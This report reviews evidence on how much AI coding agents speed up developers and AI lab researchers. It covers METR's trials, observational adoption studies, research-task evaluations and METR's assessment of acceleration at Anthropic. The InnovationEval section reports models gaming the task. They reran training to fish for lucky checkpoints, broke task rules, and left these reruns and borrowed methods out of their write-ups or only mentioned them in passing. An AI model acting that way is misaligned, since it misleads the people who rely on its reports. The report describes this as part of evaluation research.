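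Practice with agents is the strongest reason to expect lab staff to do better than the trial participants, but the trials provide the least evidence about it, and the subgroup results don't supply what is missing. Those results are good enough to reject a single speedup factor for everyone with "experience", and they give some reason to expect smaller gains on familiar work. They are too imprecise to support a correction, such as reducing the 26% from the company experiments because lab staff are senior.

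More direct evidence is hard to get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that didn't test how knowing one's own code affects the gain, because every participant worked on the same supplied script. METR also examined Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't use it to check how closely the company's staff resemble the trial participants.

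## Have newer tools overturned the 2025 result?

Lab staff also work with much newer tools than the people in these comparisons did. Becker and colleagues measured their slowdown in early 2025, when coding agents had only just become available in ordinary code editors. If later agents save time on tasks where the early ones slowed people down, that result may have little bearing on a lab today.

### From suggested lines to delegated jobs

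The main change in AI coding tools since 2022 is that developers can hand over more of a job. When GitHub launched Copilot in June 2022 as an autocomplete tool, the developer still wrote the program and decided on every line. In September 2023 Copilot and Cursor added chat inside the editor. Developers could then ask for a function or an explanation without switching to a browser, but they often still had to fit the answer into the program.

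From early 2025, agents could search a project, edit several files, run the tests and correct their own mistakes while the developer watched and approved the changes. Demirer and colleagues distinguish these interactive agents from autonomous ones, which work on a task alone and return a pull request. GitHub released an autonomous agent in May 2025, and developers can use Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex either way.

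Autocomplete mostly saves typing. An autonomous agent can save a developer nearly all of the time a job takes, except for instructions and review, but only if the developer has other work to do meanwhile and the result doesn't need hours of repair.

| Kind of tool | What the developer still does | Trials with a no-AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, from 2022 | Writes the program, accepts or rejects suggested lines | Peng and colleagues; Cui and colleagues |
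| Chat and edits on request, from 2023 | Describes a change and fits the answer into the code | Paradis and colleagues, together with autocomplete |
| Interactive agent, from early 2025 | Gives instructions, watches, approves changes | Becker and colleagues |
| Autonomous agent, from mid-2025 | Assigns a job and reviews the result | METR's second trial, in part |

The slowdown trial took place when coding agents were very new. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, note that Cursor's agent came out in November 2024 and became the default mode in February 2025, the month the trial began. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that the agent had limited capabilities and that the developers used it interactively instead of leaving it to work alone. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*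 (2026) counts the trial among studies of first-generation tools. That label is too strong, since Cursor's agent could already edit many files and run commands. However, the trial did not test handing whole jobs to the agent.

### METR's second trial

In August 2025, METR started another trial with the same method to find out whether newer tools had changed the result (METR, 2026). Ten of the original 16 developers returned, and METR recruited 47 new ones. The 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience and supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the slowdown trial.

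The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less (95% interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone is clear evidence of a speedup.

The evidence for a change since early 2025 is stronger than the evidence for a speedup. Tasks went from taking 19% more time with AI to taking 18% less, so time with AI fell by about 31% relative to time without it (0.82/1.19 = 0.69). This change is about 2.3 standard errors from zero, according to a rough calculation from the published intervals that treats the two trials as independent. The new recruits' result differs from the original slowdown by about 2.1 standard errors. The slowdown is therefore unlikely to have disappeared by chance alone.

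Better tools are the obvious explanation, but the developers and their projects also changed. The returning developers had had more time to practice with AI, and they may differ from the six who did not come back. The new recruits worked on a wider range of projects.

Some people cited the METR figures as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objects that METR had called its own data too compromised to support such a claim. The 18% also comes from only ten developers, and the figure for the other 47 was much smaller.

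METR originally called the data only very weak evidence about the size of any improvement, while its *Progress Report* (2026) says the data suggest that newer models cause "material acceleration". These descriptions can both be right if the evidence shows the direction of the change but not its size.

### The missing developers and tasks

METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its figures, mainly because the trial missed some developers and tasks. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR they had withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR attributes this mostly to developers' higher expectations of AI, but thinks the pay cut contributed.

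A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers withhold some tasks from it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, seven of them take 9 hours each and three take 3 hours each. The whole list then takes $7 \times 9 + 3 \times 3 = 72$ hours instead of 100, a saving of 28% and a speedup factor of 1.39. If the developer withholds the three tasks on which AI helps most, the other seven take 63 hours instead of 70, so the trial finds a saving of 10%, a factor of 1.11. Even with perfect random assignment, that estimate is almost two-thirds lower than the 28% saving across all ten tasks.

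More generally, if $w$ is the withheld share of the work, measured in hours without AI, then

$$\text{true saving} = (1 - w) \times \text{saving on submitted tasks} + w \times \text{saving on withheld tasks}.$$

The trial estimates only the time saved on submitted tasks, which was 4% for the new recruits. Suppose they withheld 30% of their work. If AI would have saved 70% of the time on that work, the true saving is about 24%. If it would have saved 20%, the true saving is about 9%. METR did not measure the share of work withheld or how much time AI would have saved on it. In the survey, 30% to 50% of developers said they withheld some work, but the share of work they withheld could be much smaller. If it was only 10%, and AI would have saved 70% of the time on it, the true saving is about 11%.

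Developers also abandoned some tasks after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the remaining ones make unaided work look faster than it was, which again understates AI's benefit.

Parallel agents cause a different problem, because developers may work on something else while an agent runs. Suppose a developer works on two tasks at once for three hours and records three hours for each, or six in total. If each task would have taken two and a half hours without AI, or five in total, the trial would show a slowdown even though the developer finished two hours sooner. Recording only the minutes spent typing instructions could have the opposite effect, making AI appear to save more time than it did.

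Some developers also told METR that their code quality, or how much they tested and documented, depended on whether they used AI. Writing extra tests with AI would make it look slower than it is for equivalent work, and writing worse code with it would make it look faster. METR judged this problem and the difficulty of recording time less severe than the missing developers and tasks.

Calling the result a lower bound is therefore a judgment about which errors matter most. It also assumes that developers can tell where AI helps. In the slowdown trial, they were wrong about the average effect, but their forecasts contained some information about which tasks suited AI better. TFD found a similar but uncertain pattern in the later data. This makes METR's view of the direction plausible, but it isn't enough to estimate how much the trial missed.

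### What happened when people adopted agents

Observational studies avoid some of these problems because nobody has to give up AI. But people and companies choose when to adopt a tool, and they may do so just as their work is changing for other reasons.

The Cursor study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago used the release of Cursor's agent as a natural experiment. It covered 86,665 developers in 1,000 organizations, but the 39% gain in merged pull requests comes from comparing 24 organizations with 8 others, according to LeadDev. A few unusual companies could change that figure considerably. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise significantly, which is some reassurance that the extra pull requests were not simply bad code.

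RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that more experienced developers were slightly more likely to ask an agent for a plan before any code, and that people who planned first accepted more of the agent's output. Lab staff may also benefit from planning first, but the study does not show that planning caused the higher acceptance.

Results from open-source projects are less encouraging. He et al. compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated code checks rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both stayed high. The analysis suggests that the added warnings and complexity slowed later work. A trial built from two-hour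 tasks would miss this delayed slowdown, so its result could overstate the benefit of AI as well as understate it.

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, used a similar method to study projects that began accepting pull requests written by agents, mostly in mid-2025. Commits rose by 36% in projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool, but by only 3% (95% range from roughly 14% fewer to 23% more) where developers already used an AI code editor. The second group was small, with 117 projects and 73 comparison projects, and AI use that left no trace in a project's files could put that project in the wrong group. Code complexity rose by more than a third in both groups.

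The 3% is an estimate of how much agents added for people who already had AI. The slowdown trial instead measured how AI changed people's speed compared with having no AI at all, which is also what insiders usually estimate. A lab could therefore gain little from its latest tool and still have gained a lot from all its AI tools together.

Microsoft's 2026 rollout also added agents to earlier tools, but there the gain lasted. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate that adopters merged 29% more pull requests than expected in February and 20% more in March and April, though the drop could be chance. They suggest that the gain may have lasted because the agents were newer than the version of Cursor that He and colleagues studied. They also suggest that averages for whole projects may fall as less enthusiastic users join.

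The study also compared each engineer's weeks of heavier and lighter agent use. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they did not use one, and 50% more when they used one on at least five days. This comparison removes fixed differences between people, but not differences between weeks. An engineer with many easy changes to make in a given week may both use the agent more and merge more. The gain was 25% in weeks with Copilot CLI and 11% in weeks with Claude Code. Such a large gap between two tools of the same kind suggests that a good part of the measured gains may come from who used the tools and for what.

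Demirer and colleagues provide the broadest comparison across generations of tools. In their data, developers with autocomplete made about 40% more commits. Adding interactive agents raised the gain to 140%, and adding autonomous ones raised it to 180%. The increases also followed the timing of major model launches, as one would expect if better models caused them.

Their figure for autocomplete can be roughly compared with one from random assignment. Cui and colleagues estimated that the same kind of tool increased commits by only about 14%. That estimate was imprecise and the developers were different, but the gap is a reason to suspect that people who adopt AI by choice were already about to do more work. Even if the newer study's estimates are taken at face value, software releases rose by about 30% with all three kinds of tool, compared with 10% with autocomplete. Newer tools have raised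 finished output, but by much less than the number of commits suggests.

People also take time to find out what a new model can do. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) describes joint research by Cursor and Sarkar on 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026. Developers first used better models for more work of the same difficulty, and moved to harder tasks after four to six weeks. Over the whole period, simple requests rose by 22% and complex ones by 68%. These figures come from Cursor, which sells the tool, and they count messages, so they do not show that anyone worked faster. But they suggest that a trial in the first weeks after a model's release could miss some of its uses.

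### Later comparisons with people working unaided

Very few newer studies include a group that worked without AI, and most of those provide little evidence about current agents. In January 2026, Anthropic published a randomized trial on how developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI took about 23 minutes and those without took 25, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial tested an older chat assistant. According to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*, the assistant used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing requests.

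A small industrial comparison shows that newer agents don't help in every specialized field. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), developers tried robotics tasks with an agent and without AI on two separate days. They completed 4 of 21 tasks with the agent and 14 of 21 without it. On the second day, only the developer with the most AI experience finished a task with the agent, while the most experienced robotics engineer finished none. The comparison included too few people and tasks to establish how much practice matters.

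Other researchers have stopped using a control group without AI. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small web game with either a coding agent or a restricted chatbot that gave only general code snippets. They chose the chatbot partly because participants in studies that ban AI often use it anyway. The students with the agent produced more accurate code in less time, but understood it less well. Because the study compares an agent with a weak chatbot, it can't measure how much faster people work with an agent than without AI.

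Bennett and colleagues registered a large field experiment in August 2026 that includes people working without AI, but it has no results yet. METR's 2026 pilot, which also had a no-AI condition, used a fixed research task, so its relevance depends on how well that task represents research. METR's flawed second trial is still the main randomized evidence on experienced developers using agents for their own work.

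### Why labs are ahead of the trials

The tools change in the time it takes to recruit people for a trial, collect data and publish results. METR began its second trial in August 2025 and reported it in February 2026. In March, Anthropic's research staff were already estimating their speedup with Mythos Preview, which the company officially announced in April.

The journalism site Platformer made the same complaint about the slowdown trial. Results from older tools don't set a minimum for newer ones either. He and his colleagues argue that findings about autocomplete may not apply to agents, because reviewing a large change across many files is a different job from judging one suggested line.

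Faster publication would not solve the recruitment problem. Suppose AI gives someone a speedup factor of $f$, and a trial takes it away on half of their tasks. If the tasks are equally long, the whole list takes

$$\frac{f + 1}{2}$$

times as long as it would with AI throughout. For a person with a factor of 1.2, the list takes 10% longer. For a person with a factor of 4, it takes two and a half times as long. The cost of taking part therefore rises with the gain that the trial is meant to measure, and the people who gain most have the strongest reason to refuse. A lab would face this cost across a whole team while competing with other labs. People who merely believe that they gain a lot would refuse too, so a refusal is not proof of a large speedup.

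METR has proposed shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that participants give up less by taking part and have more reason to follow the rules. After its transcript analysis, METR also suggested letting people work on several tasks at once or giving them larger tasks that suit parallel agents. Either change would make a trial more like the way lab staff work, but the trial would still need people willing to do some tasks without AI.

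These difficulties explain why a published trial may be out of date, but they don't show how large the gain is today. The 16 developers in the slowdown trial were slower with AI, whereas someone in 2024 who considered the Copilot experiments obsolete could have expected the next generation of tools to improve on the 26% gain.

Benchmark progress doesn't measure how newer tools affect developers' speed. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which automated tests judge an agent's solution. METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing solutions from recent agents. An agent can therefore get much better at passing tests while developers still have to repair or replace much of its work.

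The tasks missing from METR's second trial can't easily account for a fourfold gain either. A fourfold speedup is a 75% time saving, and the new recruits' measured saving was 4%. If AI would have cut the time on every withheld task by 90%, as in one participant's example of a 20-hour task that would take two hours with AI, the developers would have had to withhold about 83% of their work for the true saving to reach 75%. METR believes that the selection effects involved only a minority of developers and tasks. Lab staff could still be four times as fast, but most of the difference would have to come from their tools, their skill with them or the nature of their work.

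## Is research work like the tasks in the trials?

In most of the trials, developers fixed bugs, added features or wrote a small program to a specification. Lab staff do a lot of this too, but they also run experiments to answer questions nobody has answered yet. AI might help more with experiments than with software maintenance because much of the code is new, or it might help less because much of the work is not coding.

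### An issue and an experiment

Each issue in an open-source project describes a bug to fix or a feature to add. For example, an issue might report that a program crashes when it opens an empty file. A research task might be to find out whether a new training method improves a language model's reasoning.

| | Fixing the crash | Testing the training method |
|---|---|---|
| How clear success is | The crash stops, the tests pass and a maintainer accepts the change | Nobody knows the answer in advance, and "it doesn't help" may be correct |
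| How quickly someone can check it | Minutes to run the tests, perhaps days for review | Hours to weeks of training, often with repeats to rule out luck |
| How much depends on judgment | How to fit the fix into the project | Also which method to try, what to compare it with and when to give up |
| Waiting for computation | Usually little | Often longer than writing the code |

An agent fixing the crash can keep trying until the program opens the file. Work on the training method is harder to check, because a higher score could come from the method, luck or a bug in the test, and a lower score could mean that the idea is bad or that the agent implemented it badly. Agents do best when they can check their own work. In tests that METR reported in April 2026, agents reimplemented a 16,000-line program, a job that would take a person weeks, and they could use the existing program to see exactly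 what the copy had to do.

The way labs train models adds to this difference. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and math because computers can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

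Developers in the slowdown trial logged only the time they actively spent on a task. A researcher who kept the same kind of log would leave out the time spent waiting for a training run, so the log could show a large speedup even if the result came only slightly sooner.

Kwa explored this problem in a two-hour tabletop exercise, in which three METR researchers simulated two working days with imaginary AI agents that could complete many tasks that would take a human about 200 hours. Most participants estimated that they would get three to five times as much done as with the models of February 2026. But when Kwa sketched a whole project under these conditions, it took 42 days, and agents worked for only about 8 hours of that time. Much of the rest was spent on fine-tuning, review, and waiting for a lab to grant access to an unreleased model.

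In that sketch, agents take three hours to set up an evaluation that would have taken more than two weeks in 2024. Without that saving, the project would take about 56 days instead of 42, so the faster setup shortens the whole project by a factor of only 1.33 (56/42). Making the agents' 8 hours instant would shorten it further by less than 1%. The sketch is a guess about one kind of project. People can also run several projects at once to fill the waiting time, so waiting limits how soon a project ends more than how much a researcher finishes in a year.

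Whether a task is coding or research doesn't fully determine how well agents do it, though. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures from inside OpenAI. Agents completed 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. These figures measure how often agents finish work alone, not how much time they save a person. A failed attempt may still leave useful code behind, or it may waste the person's time.

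### METR's trial on a fixed research task

In November 2026 METR published a pilot trial by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud on a task closer to lab work. Every participant had to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further). Participants were randomly assigned to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and each had eight hours of active human time. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup factor of 8/4.4 = 1.8.

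Because everyone did the same task, nobody could withhold work or choose jobs that suited AI. The design also avoided the recruitment problem in METR's second developer trial, since nobody had to give up AI. But no group worked without AI, so the factor of 1.8 is the gain from replacing one model with another.

The total gain from Fable 5 depends on how much Opus 4.6 already helped, and the pilot is compatible with all three of the following cases. If Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed, as the median respondent in Anthropic's February survey estimated, Fable 5 would make them $2 \times 1.8 = 3.6$ times as fast as without AI. If Opus 4.6 made no difference, the factor would be 1.8. If it slowed them as much as the early-2025 tools slowed the open-source developers, the factor would be $0.84 \times 1.8 = 1.5$.

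The task was also unusually easy to score. A participant could run the script, read the time and try something else, and agents do well in this kind of loop. Deciding whether the fine-tuned model is any good, or was worth making, takes other skills.

Measuring the time to reach a fixed result can also make a small difference in quality look large. Suppose people with Opus 4.6 cut the script's running time from 60 minutes to 20 in eight hours. People with Fable 5 reach 20 minutes in 4.4 hours, but get it down only to 18 minutes in the remaining time. They reached the same point 1.8 times as fast, but their final script takes only 10% less time to run. These running times are invented, but gains in this kind of optimization often shrink as the easy changes run out.

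METR's pilot provides randomized evidence that a newer model can save a lot of human time on research engineering, which trials of older tools on other tasks could not provide. But it is a single pilot on one task, so it can't establish a speedup for AI research in general. METR published it as a research note, which goes through less review than its full reports.

### Three measures of the same week

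Participants in the pilot had a fixed task, but a lab's staff can change what they work on when AI makes some tasks easier. The size of the gain then depends on how it is measured, as in the example of the engineer who writes documents and pull requests. METR distinguishes three measures: uplift on old tasks (the work people did before AI), uplift on new tasks (the work they do now) and uplift in value.

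Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, write these as

$$\text{old} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^0_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^0_j}, \qquad \text{new} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^1_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^1_j}, \qquad \text{value} = \frac{u(x^1)}{u(x^0)}.$$

Here $t_j$ is the time one task of type $j$ takes, $x_j$ is the number of such tasks a person does, and $u$ is the value of the whole set. The superscript 0 means before AI and 1 means with AI.

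Before AI, a researcher might spend a 40-hour week on four core experiments of 10 hours each. With AI, each experiment takes 8 hours, which leaves 8 hours free. The researcher uses them to build eight optional tools, such as a page for browsing results. Each tool takes one hour but would have taken 10 without AI.

| | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI | Number before AI | Number with AI |
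|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core experiments | 10 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Optional tools | 10 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

The researcher could honestly report any of three uplifts. The old tasks took 40 hours and now take 32, so uplift on old tasks is 40/32 = 1.25. The new week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 120/40 = 3. If each tool is worth a quarter of an experiment, the week's value has risen from 4 experiments to $4 + 8 \times 0.25 = 6$, an uplift of 1.5.

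The uplift in value depends on what the tools are worth. If each tool is worth an eighth of an experiment, the uplift is 1.25, the same as on old tasks, and the researcher would have done just as well to run a fifth experiment. If each tool is worth as much as an experiment, the uplift is 3. A tool can hardly be worth more than an experiment, because otherwise the researcher would have been building tools before AI.

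This ordering depends on people spending their time well. If each tool is worth only a twentieth of an experiment, the uplift in value is 1.1, less than the researcher would have gained by ignoring the tools and running more experiments. People may still spend time on the tools because they overestimate AI, as the developers in the slowdown trial did, or because, as METR notes, they want to learn what it can do.

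Cunningham and Whitfill call work that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". One of them started building personal apps once a model could produce a working one on the first attempt. AI saved months of work on each app, but the author had built almost none before, which suggests that they were not worth much. Cunningham and Whitfill think such tasks may partly explain why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times as productive while economic growth stays modest.

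The trials estimate different measures:

| Study | Closest measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Old tasks | Developers listed work on their projects before chance decided whether they could use AI |
| METR, second developer trial | Between old and new tasks | Developers listed tasks after getting used to AI, but withheld some they would not do without it |
| Cui and colleagues | None exactly | A count of pull requests includes extra work but ignores its value |
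| Peng and colleagues, Paradis and colleagues | One set task | Participants could not choose their work |
| METR, fixed research task | One set task | The comparison is with an older model |

If the researcher in the example submits one pull request for each experiment or tool, the count triples from 4 to 12. That matches the uplift on new tasks only because an experiment and a tool each took ten hours by hand. If a tool had taken five hours, the uplift on new tasks would be 2, but the count would still have tripled. Company experiments can therefore mismeasure the uplift in value even when they count output perfectly.

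Insiders seem to report uplift mostly on new tasks, perhaps even when a survey tries to exclude extra projects, as Anthropic's did. Technical workers in METR's survey gave much higher estimates for speed than for value, much as in the imaginary week. Some of the gap between insiders' reports and the trial results could therefore remain even if everyone judged their own speed perfectly.

The same problem affects the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic. Kwa lists some barely useful things that METR staff have built with AI, including a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single check. AI may also use more lines for the same job. In the slowdown trial, developers with AI added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per finished pull request (range 1.22 to 2.57). Correcting for this reduces the eightfold rise to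 about 4.4-fold. Kwa also assumes that AI helps less with important code, and estimates that a researcher would be 1.84 to 2.08 times as productive with the length correction, or 2.33 to 2.66 times without it.

### The parts of research that are harder to check

Core experiments take up most of the imaginary week, so the week's value depends heavily on how much AI helps with them. The randomized trials don't cover most of what makes an experiment good, such as having the idea, choosing the comparison and interpreting the result. Tests of AI working alone cover some of this and give some idea of which work a person could hand over, though they don't measure how much AI speeds a person up.

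Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test that covers a research project from idea to result. Epoch AI gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access. Each had to invent a new method for improving a trained model, and the method had to beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which human researchers studied SDPO, a technique where a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

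Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. By a generous assessment, Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains that broke the task's rules. Even that gain seemed to come from methods Sol had already learned.

The write-ups were also misleading. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by luck more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own. A researcher who delegated this project would have to check every result, perhaps by repeating days of training, which could use up much of the time saved. A developer, by contrast, can often test a bug fix in minutes.

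The difficulty went beyond finding the idea, since newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper still failed to match its results. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly reimplementing the method without mentioning it.

InnovationEval sets a high standard, though, because it compares each model's attempt with a human idea that worked well enough to become a paper, and researchers also have many ideas that fail. It is also a single task, and the models worked alone. A researcher who supplied the idea and stopped the pointless reruns might have got much more out of the same agents.

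*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the rest of the research held them back.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested judgment alone by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the model's score runs from about 50%, the score expected from guessing, to 70%.

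Such questions have no certain answer key. Anthropic says humans often disagree about them, so the benchmark concentrates on cases where they agree. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses peer reviewers' scores for 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. In both cases, a model gets credit for agreeing with people, who may be wrong about which project would have succeeded.

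In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested judgment more directly by having models design new evaluations for METR. According to Newsroom America, METR staff considered none of the evaluations useful. But the best recent models have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task within a year.

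Epoch AI also found partial success when it tested AI models on its staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the standards on average, across tasks that included graphic design and planning research projects. In an earlier attempt, AI had failed every task that one Epoch AI researcher gave it. A plan that meets two-thirds of the standards may save its author time, or fixing it may take longer than writing one from scratch.

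The strongest result in the other direction comes from *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), which has models design experiments and interpret the results while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, does the programming. It measures how much computation a model needs to reach a given score. By this measure, across eight open-ended tasks, Opus 5.5 did 2.3 times as well as the best human expert on each task (95% range 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run.

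Choosing experiments well matters a great deal at a lab, where researchers wait for a limited supply of chips. If AI's choices give the same answer with half the computation, they ease that shortage, which faster coding can't do. But Sherburn supplied the research problems, so the test leaves out the choice of what to work on. Its measure may also exaggerate small differences, as the time measure in METR's pilot may. Since December 2025, the computation advantage has doubled about every three months, while the models' final scores have stayed on their earlier, much slower trend.

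Newer models than most of these have since appeared. In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Later evidence mostly supports this, except that AI now also seems to do well at designing experiments for a given problem.

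### More new code, and more that is not code

There are good reasons to expect AI to help researchers more than it helped the open-source maintainers. Code for an experiment is often new and disposable, so an agent needs less unwritten knowledge to write it. METR's pilot also suggests that newer models have made research engineering considerably faster.

There are equally good reasons to expect a smaller benefit in research. Researchers spend time choosing questions, doubting results and waiting for runs, and the trials provide almost no evidence that AI shortens this work. Faster coding can also lengthen the queue for chips, because researchers then have more experiments to run.

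AI can help with a smaller part of a researcher's week than a maintainer's and still save the researcher more time, if it speeds up that part enough. Suppose a maintainer spends 32 hours a week coding in a familiar project and 8 reviewing other people's work. If AI makes the coding 1.2 times as fast, the same work takes $32/1.2 + 8 = 34.7$ hours, an overall speedup of 1.15 times. Now suppose a researcher spends 20 hours on experiment code and 20 on everything else. If AI makes the coding 4 times as fast, the same work takes $20/4 + 20 = 25$ hours, an overall speedup of 1.6 times.

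To work four times as fast, the researcher would have to fit the old week's work into 10 hours. The code takes 5 of those, so the other 20 hours of work would also have to shrink to 5. AI would need to speed up judgment, discussion and interpretation as much as it speeds up programming. TasteVal gives some hope that it can do this for experiment design, but the other tests give little reason to think it has done so across the whole job.

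People can also rearrange their week. How much that helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues estimate at only 0.25 for public software projects. Kwa argues that such a low figure does not fit Anthropic, because researchers would move most of the time they saved on coding to other work, and code output could then rise eightfold only if AI made coding much faster. At an elasticity of 0.3, coding would have to be about 114 times as fast and take up only 3.5% of researchers' time, which Kwa finds implausible.

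The argument is weaker if much of the new code is padding. If useful code grew 4.4 times instead of eight, the same formula requires coding to be only about 20 times as fast and to take up about 11% of working time. That is harder to rule out at a company where agents write most of the code. Records of how researchers spent their hours before and after they got agents would help settle the question, because the two assumptions imply very different divisions of working time.

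## Measurements taken inside a lab

A lab also keeps records that don't depend on staff estimates of their own speed, such as benchmark scores, computing power and the amount of code people merge. If AI makes researchers several times as fast, the records should show the lab's models improving faster. In the second half of 2026 Anthropic let METR look at its records.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

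The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

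The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask to try these models, but METR did learn when each one became available to most employees. Those dates matter because a model can help with research long before the public sees it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible.

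Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported that the company was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year before. That claim is broader than METR's finding, which covers tasks with gradable results. METR considers the link between these tasks and wider real-world ability uncertain.

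The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis | Pace of improvement, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
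| Index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers error in each model's score but not the choice of models to include. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed. Other assumptions give figures as low as 1.1, or hardly any acceleration, and Brinsa reports that most of them fit the data about equally well.

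METR has two possible explanations for the lower figure with all developers included. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like acceleration. The newest models get nearly everything right on many tests, so their scores are less informative.

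METR's overall judgment also rests on evidence it could not publish. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw it might still not reach METR's figure.

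Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment, and METR disclosed some reasons for caution about it. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions. Partway through, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on that point.

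### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A lab can speed up for reasons that have nothing to do with AI tools. Epoch AI earlier analyzed several measures of AI progress and found an acceleration that seemed to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer, so the acceleration probably came from a new kind of model, regardless of whether people or AI tools wrote its code.

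METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. It thinks factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas.

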